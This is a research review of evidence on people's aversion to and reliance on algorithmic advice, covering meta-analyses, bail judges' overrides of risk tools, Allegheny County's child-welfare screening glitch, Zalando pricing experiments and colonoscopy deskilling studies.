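Two meta-analyses published in 2025 each combined the results of many studies. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative *d* here means that people responded less favourably to AI than to a human. If responses are normally distributed, a *d* of −0.2 means that a randomly chosen person judging the human would respond more favourably than one judging the AI about 56% of the time, so the two groups overlap heavily.

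*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients may prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI system because they want someone to consider their own circumstances.

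People turned against AI if they either saw it as less capable or wanted personalisation. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a *d* of −0.43 where people saw AI as capable but wanted personalisation, and −0.47 where they saw it as less capable and personalisation did not matter. The second figure does not show bias, because preferring humans is reasonable if the AI is worse. The framework explains preferences by what people believe about an AI system, but those beliefs still have to be checked for accuracy.

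The other synthesis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average *d* of −0.21. The paper is about consumers, and its results vary widely. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, their published output, 95% of comparable new results should fall between −1.20 (strong aversion) and 0.78 (strong appreciation). An employer therefore cannot use the average to predict how a particular group of staff will react to a particular tool.

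| Results included | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Published before 2010 | −0.33 |
| Published 2010–2014 | −0.47 |
| Published 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Published from 2020 | −0.12 |
| AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performed equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performed better | −0.11 |
| Human was an expert | −0.27 |
| Human was not an expert | 0.01 |

People were most negative when the AI performed worst, so these studies partly measure a sensible response to quality. When the AI performed better than the human, the average response was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But people still showed some resistance to AI that performed as well as the human, which quality alone cannot explain.

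Aversion was also much weaker in the newest studies. From 2020 onwards, the average for judgements of competence and similar qualities was 0.02, practically zero, but the average for behaviour was still −0.19. People may therefore rate an AI system as highly as a person and still be a little less willing to use it. The newest studies in the sample date from 2023, before most of the AI tools that employers now use.

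When each participant judged both a human and an AI, the average effect was −0.38, twice the figure for studies in which each person judged only one. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. Their published output gives weaker support for this when the features of realism are considered separately, since field settings, real incentives and measures of behaviour each made no significant difference. Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field, too few to say much about how people behave at work.

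The two syntheses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots (*d* = −0.83). The latter estimate comes from only 13 results, and neither finding should guide a warehouse's decision about buying robots.

### Never seeing whether rejected advice was right

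Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast, but workers often see it only for some cases, and their own decisions affect which ones. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, of the business school ESMT Berlin. In their example, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor does what seems best for each patient and revises their opinion of the machine whenever a result shows whether it was right.

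Doctors get biopsy results only for patients who have the biopsy. Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 20 patients whom the doctor considers healthy, and the doctor orders none. If six of them have cancer, the doctor does not learn that the machine was right about those six, at least until symptoms appear, or that it was wrong about the other 14. The doctor's opinion of the machine therefore stays the same, and the doctor remains as likely to overrule it.

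De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a doctor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never dismissing it entirely. The doctor may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. Neither outcome requires a dislike of machines. Selective learning can therefore make workers look stubborn when they have had no chance to find out whether the machine is better. It can also lead them to keep an objection that is out of date. A manager who stopped following Amazon's AutoFlow program in 2019 would have had little chance to notice that it later improved.

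Amazon could find out how good its software's rejected recommendations are without enforcing all of them. When a manager disagrees with the software in a low-risk case, Amazon could choose at random which one to follow, then compare the results. If it enforced every recommendation, it would instead have no evidence of how well the managers' choices work.

### Accepting bad advice

An experiment that gives people only good advice can show when they wrongly reject advice, but not when they wrongly accept it. To detect automation bias, researchers must give people wrong advice along with evidence that it is wrong, and see how many follow it anyway. The main experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation were not designed for this, but some of their results show how people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice could do harm.

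One of Logg and colleagues' questions asked whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice put the probability at 12%, and the event happened on 29 December. A participant who began at 40% and moved halfway towards the advice would have ended at 26%, further from what happened. The advice may have been reasonable when the forecasters gave it, since events with a 12% chance sometimes occur. But on that question, a professional would have made a better forecast by ignoring the advice than by following it.

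In Dietvorst and colleagues' mathematics test study, one group saw the model's forecast before making each of their own and could use it as they pleased. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model, using its forecast as a starting point for their own. This helped them avoid very large errors because the model was fairly good. Anchoring on a bad model could have caused errors they would otherwise have avoided.

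The same problem affects attempts to make people less averse to algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on such interventions and found an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*. The researchers recommend further tests of telling people how many others found an algorithm useful and of framing the task as more objective.

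Neither approach makes the algorithm more accurate. If a vendor tells staff that 10,000 other users like its tool, but most of those users never checked its output, the number is no better as evidence than a complaint that nineteen workers copied from a colleague. An employer who wants better decisions has to measure whether staff reject more of the bad recommendations and accept more of the good ones, because a rise in acceptance alone could mean that staff have stopped checking the tool's output.

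### From the laboratory to the workplace

Some of the evidence for suspecting a bias against algorithms comes from outside the laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis by William Grove and others of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. In a follow-up, they cite a survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions. If a method is usually better and most professionals don't use it, their clients probably get worse predictions.

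The experiments suggest why reluctance could persist. Even an excellent forecasting tool makes mistakes, and people seem to hold a mistake against a tool more than they would against a person. A tool that makes fewer mistakes than people can therefore still lose support each time it fails, while people's mistakes seem normal. Experienced staff may also feel sure that they see something the tool misses, as participants did even when there was nothing more to see. If so, an employer who waits for staff to be comfortable may wait indefinitely, and in medicine the delay would harm patients.

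An average over many forecasting tasks does not show that the tool an employer has bought is better than that employer's staff. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the model was the better choice in every condition of every study, so anyone who rejected it was making a mistake. This was a sensible way to test whether people reject better tools, but it cannot show how often reluctant workers are doing so, because the researchers had determined which was better before anyone took part.

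The participants also lacked most of what could make a worker's objection valuable. They had the same facts as the model and could not visit a site or talk to a customer. They saw 10 or 15 forecasts, while a worker may see thousands. This short practice misled some of them. In the first admissions study, about a third of those who saw both their own results and the model's did at least as well as the model. That gave them some grounds for choosing their own forecasts, though the model was better in the long run.

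Participants in the 2015 studies had to commit to a single forecaster for all their paid forecasts, whereas many workers can follow a tool on ordinary cases and override it on strange ones. In the first study, choosing the wrong forecaster cost an average of 40 cents. Someone with more at stake might think harder and choose the model, or might become more cautious and reject it. Participants also didn't risk losing a job to the model or having to face an injured colleague or an angry customer after following bad advice. They had no manager to impress, which is the motive in Weitzner's model.

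The experiments are still useful to an employer because they bear on how often staff complain about sound tools. In the earlier example, 30% of workers complained vaguely about a sound tool, and one such complaint raised the probability of a fault from 10% to 18%. If seeing a few ordinary errors raises that 30% to 50%, and complaints about faulty tools stay as common as before, a vague complaint raises the probability only to about 12%. If false but specific objections become more common in the same proportion, from 3% to 5%, a specific objection still raises it to 44%. A complaint that a tool got one case wrong is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but an objection that names the kind of case it gets wrong is still worth investigating.

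An employer can also use Logg and colleagues' design. If experienced planners review and endorse a set of staffing recommendations, the company can truthfully present them to some managers as the software's and to others as the planners'. If managers reject both equally often, aversion to algorithms does not explain the rejections, although the managers may still be overconfident. If they reject more of those labelled as the software's, the label is affecting their judgement, but the recommendations could still be bad.

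## Records of workers overriding algorithms on the job

People in the laboratory experiments had little chance to draw on information the model lacked. Judges, doctors and call workers often have such information, and many of the organisations they work for record what the tool recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. These records are the most direct evidence of whether the worker or the tool is right when they disagree, but they are easy to misread because the worker's decision often determines whether anyone can find out which was right.

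### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Bail judges decide whether an arrested person can go home until the case is over. By law, these judges could consider only the risks that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A risk assessment tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 18% of 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

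Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. To compare the judge with the tool, a researcher needs to know the rate if the 80 people with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. The judge did release 70 of those people, and 8 of them committed misconduct. The other ten stayed in jail, so what they would have done is unknown. The tool's rate could be anywhere from 10% (8 in 80), if all ten would have behaved, to 22.5% (18 in 80), if all ten would have committed misconduct, so the judge could have done worse than the tool or much better.

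This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. Making the most and least favourable assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing does little to narrow the answer. In the 2023 working-paper version of the study, Angelova and colleagues report that under such assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have done worse than the tool.

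The researchers filled the gap using the court's rota. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and judges working at similar times saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. If one such judge releases all 80 of the lowest-scoring people in a similar hundred, and ten of them commit misconduct, the tool's misconduct rate is about 12.5%. The stricter judge's discretion therefore raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Where no judge had released everyone below a given score, the researchers drew a line through the results of judges with different release rates and extended it to 100%.

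The example compares the judge and the tool at the same release rate, 80%, and so did the study. A judge may override a tool just because they want to release more people than its designers did, which is not evidence of skill or a lack of it. If both release the same number of people, any difference in misconduct must come from whom they choose to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The people they kept in jail were therefore, on average, less risky than the people they released.

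These results depend on how well the researchers extended their lines. But when they extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges might have been trying to prevent violent crime and cared less about missed court dates. The result was almost the same, with 91% doing worse.

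### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges did better, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so the better judges' success was not just luck.

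Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had very probably done worse than the tool with all the rest. Both groups used the facts available to the tool, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way. The researchers then modeled each group's habits using only those facts. The two models' decisions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the tool's. But the better judges' real decisions did better than their model's, while the weaker judges' did worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from private information, meaning anything about a defendant that the tool did not use.

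Some of this information was in the written report that every judge received. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact helped much in predicting misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others noted by a pretrial officer, even though these factors did predict misconduct. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts, especially race.

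The weaker judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not detectably change. A worker who has just seen a tool fail badly may similarly overreact by rejecting its advice in cases where the failure is irrelevant.

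Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on how the groups differed as suggestive, but it does show that having private information is not enough to improve decisions. All the judges had some, and most seem to have made worse decisions by trying to use it.

However, the bail judges had little chance to gather private information. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A warehouse manager who can watch packages piling up has much more information, so the 90% figure is a poor estimate of how often such a manager would be wrong.

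### Call workers and a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information, and a fault in their screening tool gave researchers a rare chance to see whether they used that information. The workers answer a hotline and decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts removal from the home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

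For a time, a technical glitch caused some database queries to return zeros instead of details of a family's history, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to December 2017.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have scored high enough to need a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they followed it less when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged as needing approval, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the glitch. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and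 around 30% of the others.

Later events suggest that these overrides were good decisions. When workers investigated a call in that middle range whose score was too low, the county opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other calls in the range. Selective labels affect this comparison too, because the county learned little about the families it did not investigate. The comparison can show that workers chose well among the calls they pursued, but not how many serious calls they dismissed.

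De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but their explanation is convincing. The workers had heard the call, and they could still open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. The tool showed them only a score, and the researchers think workers might have detected the glitch if they had also seen the data behind it. The workers seem to have corrected errors in many individual cases without identifying the fault that caused them.

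The study has two limits. Many of the errors were mild, with the displayed score equal or close to the correct one, so workers usually did not have to resist badly wrong advice. Workers were also much better at noticing scores that were too low than ones that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with accurate ones. This may reflect caution as much as failure to notice the errors, since the service's main worry is missing an endangered child.

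Most of the bail judges did worse than a tool that worked as its designers intended, whereas the call workers were correcting a tool that had been given false data. A person who can see the correct records may outperform a model that has the wrong ones without being better at forecasting, and the Allegheny study does not show that the workers would have outperformed a properly working tool.

### Testing for knowledge the tool lacks

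Staff may have useful information that a tool lacks even if their decisions are worse overall, so comparing accuracy cannot show whether they have it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a test that uses pairs of cases that look identical in the data available to the tool. The table gives four invented pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have the same recorded facts, and a doctor decides whether to admit each one to hospital.

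| Doctor's decision | Who needed to be in hospital | What swapping the two decisions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Admits Ana, sends Ben home | Ana only | Turn two right decisions into two wrong ones |
| Admits Carl, sends Dora home | Dora only | Turn two wrong decisions into two right ones |
| Admits Ed, sends Fay home | Both | Leave one right and one wrong |
| Admits Gus and Hana | Gus only | Change nothing |

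If the doctor knows nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, it is a matter of chance which of two identical patients gets the bed. Over many pairs, swapping the decisions should then do good about as often as harm, so results like Carl and Dora's should be as common as results like Ana and Ben's. If swapping nearly always does harm, the doctor must be distinguishing between patients whom the tool cannot tell apart. In statistical terms, the test looks for evidence against

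*Y* ⊥ *D* | *X*,

which means that for someone who already has the recorded facts *X*, the doctor's decision *D* gives no further clue to the outcome *Y*.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. If the doctors had known only the score's inputs, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in ten billion. Doctors can also ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score leaves out.

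But even with their private information, the doctors were slightly less accurate than a simple rule would have been. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and they were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and admitted almost as many of the patients who needed care. It would probably be best to combine the score with doctors' knowledge, for example by using the score to decide most cases and asking doctors for information it leaves out.

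Accuracy is a doubtful standard here, however, because it counts every error equally. The most accurate cut-off, 7, was right 79% of the time but would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to be in hospital, while the doctors sent home about 1%. An employer who judged by accuracy alone would therefore prefer a rule that most patients would find alarming. Before deciding that an override was a mistake, an employer has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

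The test is easier to run on a tool that uses nine facts than on one that uses hundreds, because identical pairs are rarer when there are more facts to match. A positive result shows only that staff know something missing from this tool's data, so it may support adding blood thinner use to the score instead of leaving the decision to doctors. The test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, which is often false.

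The question becomes much harder when this assumption fails, as a study of college advising shows. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who used automated alerts to find students at risk and then decided how to help them. One student had a medical condition, not covered by the alerts, that made long walks impossible, so the adviser built a timetable with classrooms close together. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning the adviser used such knowledge to choose help that suited the student.

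Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that experts are targeting their help well. If advisers give extra help to students whose troubles don't appear in the records, those students may have worse grades than the others even though the help works. So the researchers also read the advisers' notes, which often mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. An employer with only a database of overrides and results would lack that evidence.

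### Packers and pricing managers

Workers sometimes override an algorithm because its instructions are hard to carry out. In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed the work. They distinguish two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the packer has a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a coat will compress. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instruction exactly, and may use a larger box because fitting everything into the small one is fiddly.

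A complexity deviation can reveal a fault in the tool, even though it may look like laziness. The original algorithm was designed to fill boxes as fully as possible, regardless of whether a person could easily pack them that way. Sun and colleagues built a new version that predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the rate of switching on those packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers' behaviour was useful to the engineers even though the packers had not persuaded anyone that the instructions were wrong, and perhaps had not thought of them as wrong.

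Alibaba could observe how long each package took, so it had no selective labels problem. A company that lacks such records can solve the problem by blocking overrides at random, as the online fashion retailer Zalando did with prices. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who each specialise in one type of clothing, can replace it with a deeper discount, but they set the same one for every country. They might do better than the algorithm because they follow fashion trends it can't observe, or worse because they ignore differences between markets that it can observe.

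Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments there, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. They used the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's. They then randomly blocked some of the half of overrides that looked worst by this measure, for 15 days and without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The increase is probably so large because these products earned little at the managers' prices.

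In the second experiment, on about 650,000 products, they blocked overrides at random, regardless of their predicted quality. Where a manager had set a discount, blocking it reduced revenue by 38% but had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the half of overrides predicted to be better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though the increase was not statistically significant. Zalando could therefore have gained by using these predictions to decide which overrides to allow.

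The reason this worked limits how far other employers can copy it. Zalando's algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change. Huelden and colleagues believe that managers' best overrides succeeded because they went beyond those limits when the forecast also favoured a lower price. If so, the managers were sometimes agreeing with the forecast rather than adding information it lacked. A filter built from a tool's own forecasts will tend to reject overrides based on information the forecasts leave out, as safety objections often are. A retailer may accept losing some good discounts, but a hospital that filtered doctors' overrides this way might block the ones it most needed.

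The experiments also lasted only two weeks. Managers sometimes cut prices because they expect too much stock to be left over, and the benefit of clearing it might take longer to appear.

### What override counts can show

Employers often know how many times workers have overridden a tool long before they have evidence of whether those overrides were good decisions. In hiring, the number seems informative. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), which Angelova and colleagues cite, found that managers with higher override rates made worse hires. But among the bail judges, the override rate did not distinguish good judges from bad. The count alone cannot distinguish an overconfident manager from one whose cases the tool handles badly.

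A low count of overrides can be equally misleading. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from a decision, perhaps because they expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended it. People may then follow a tool to avoid blame, whether or not they think it is right. This is another reason not to treat a fall in overrides, such as the one Amazon hoped for in its warehouses, as a sign that a tool has improved.

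### The case against relying on human oversight

Many governments let officials use algorithms for serious decisions only if a person has the final say. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they rest on the false assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Most research, Green says, finds that people are bad at this. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and training or explanations of the algorithm's output do little to help. Requiring human oversight therefore gives the public a false sense of security. It also shifts blame for the algorithm's errors from the leaders who adopted it to front-line staff who have little control over it.

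Green argues that if an agency does not trust a tool without frequent overrides, it should improve the tool or stop using it. Before adopting a tool, the agency should have to justify the choice in public and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

The later bail study strongly supports Green's claim that the power to override is not a safeguard in itself, since most of the judges had that power and used it badly. The Allegheny study is the main evidence against the claim. Green acknowledges it as an exception but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The emergency doctors fit neither view neatly, because they had real knowledge that was not included in the score, yet a simple cut-off would still have been slightly more accurate.

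The records suggest that Green is right about how workers perform on average but too pessimistic about the exceptions. A minority of judges consistently improved on their tool, and Zalando's forecasts could identify a large group of overrides that made money. An agency that removed everyone's discretion because most people use it badly would lose these benefits and would have no protection if a database began returning zeros.

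Green's argument also applies less to objections than to overrides. To override well, a worker has to be right about each case, often quickly. A worker who objects that a tool fails on a certain kind of case leaves someone else to check the claim and fix the fault, which is the remedy Green prefers. Overrides can also lead to a fix if somebody examines them. The Allegheny workers investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. If an analyst had asked why and compared the scores with the families' records, they might have found the glitch sooner, which is a good argument for auditing overrides routinely.

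### When overrides help

Overrides seem to help most when the tool's data are wrong or incomplete and the worker can see the facts it lacks. An employer can easily remove this advantage by accident. If the county had tried to save its workers time by showing them a score instead of the records, they would have had only the call itself to check the wrong scores against. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would catch as many errors as those who had learned the job without it. Their data come from the tool's first 17 months, when most of the staff presumably remembered working without it.

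The extra facts also have to matter for the outcome, and the worker has to give them the right weight. Few people can learn to weigh facts well if they never see the results of their decisions, so Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who later committed misconduct.

Few employers will have enough data on each worker to identify those who override well and let only them override freely. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Employers would usually do better to compare kinds of override, such as those that cite a fact missing from the tool's data and those that give no reason, because they can pool many workers' decisions.

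Most of the tools in these studies are old or simple. The bail tool added up points for facts like age and prior convictions. The Glasgow-Blatchford score dates from 2000, and the Allegheny data end in 2017. A newer method does not necessarily change the result much. When Angelova and colleagues gave a machine-learning model the same inputs as the bail tool, it reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

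A general-purpose AI model can read a doctor's notes or a transcript of a hotline call, so it can use some information that previously only the worker had. Overrides that relied on that information should become less useful. But such models also write reports and computer code, where a worker has to check a long piece of work instead of comparing one number with what they know. The record of judges correcting a points system is therefore a poor guide to how well people will catch errors in such work.

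## Before-and-after measurements of skill

The Allegheny call workers could correct false scores partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers who rely on a tool may lose the ability to do the task without it. This loss, called deskilling, is a common objection to AI at work, and it can be a sound objection even when the tool performs well. Staff who can no longer do the task themselves are also less likely to notice when the tool does it badly, so a lack of complaints from them is weaker evidence that the tool works well.

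### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

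Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades in the same way, and people acquire it only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Monitoring the machinery is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge which of those decisions to accept.

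Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they have to, while those who lose them are left with a job that is boring but carries great responsibility. Skill is also a large part of a worker's status, and Bainbridge noted that deskilled workers may insist on high pay as the last symbol of that status. The night-shift operators may have been protecting the plant, their status or both, although in an override log their actions would look like simple disobedience.

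If deskilling makes workers less likely to recognise a fault, an employer learns less from them whether they object or not, even if none of them is afraid to speak. In the earlier example, the employer sees a 10% chance of a serious fault, and 36% of workers would make a specific, checkable objection if the fault existed, compared with 3% if it did not. One worker's objection raises the chance of a fault to 57%, and the absence of one lowers it to 7%. Suppose that deskilled workers recognise the fault only a third as often, so that 12% object when it exists, while false objections stay at 3%. An objection then raises the chance only to 31%, and the absence of one lowers it only to 9%.

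### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

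Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using a tool in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The centres were in a larger trial in which the tool was on for some dates and off for others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors worked without it. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies done in the roughly three months before the tool arrived with 648 done in the roughly three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

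The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. If the tool caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline in their detection.

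The study had no comparison group of doctors who went without the tool during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, counting those done with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

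In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined and the tool made up about half of the loss. But the result also makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that there were fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the six-point fall in detection without AI had nothing to do with skill.

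Budzyń and colleagues also lacked data on withdrawal time, roughly how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, considers this an important gap and suspects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustment. The fall was also largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, where it dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%. A few unusually good months followed by ordinary ones would produce the same pattern.

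Even if the tool was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the tool was on. A detection rate cannot show whether a doctor has stopped searching as hard, and could presumably start again, or can no longer recognise a flat adenoma and would need retraining.

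Budzyń and two co-authors later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter is also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly treats the study as an early signal from one before-and-after comparison. That is a fair reading. The study is a good reason to measure unaided skill elsewhere, but an employer should not conclude from it that a six-point loss is likely.

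### The Norwegian trial

A prospective trial in Norway followed endoscopists before they had a detection tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which does not require a laboratory report. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

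| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, neither group did significantly better or worse once the tool was removed than at the start. The trial therefore does not confirm the Polish result for either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

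The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the tool, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the tool is removed. That would fit both studies, and would point to a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability. But it would not reassure a hospital that plans to keep its tool permanently.

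The estimate for the experienced doctors is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention algorithm aversion as a possible reason, and some endoscopists found the tool's sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose much skill to it, so the trial provides little evidence about experienced doctors who come to depend on one.

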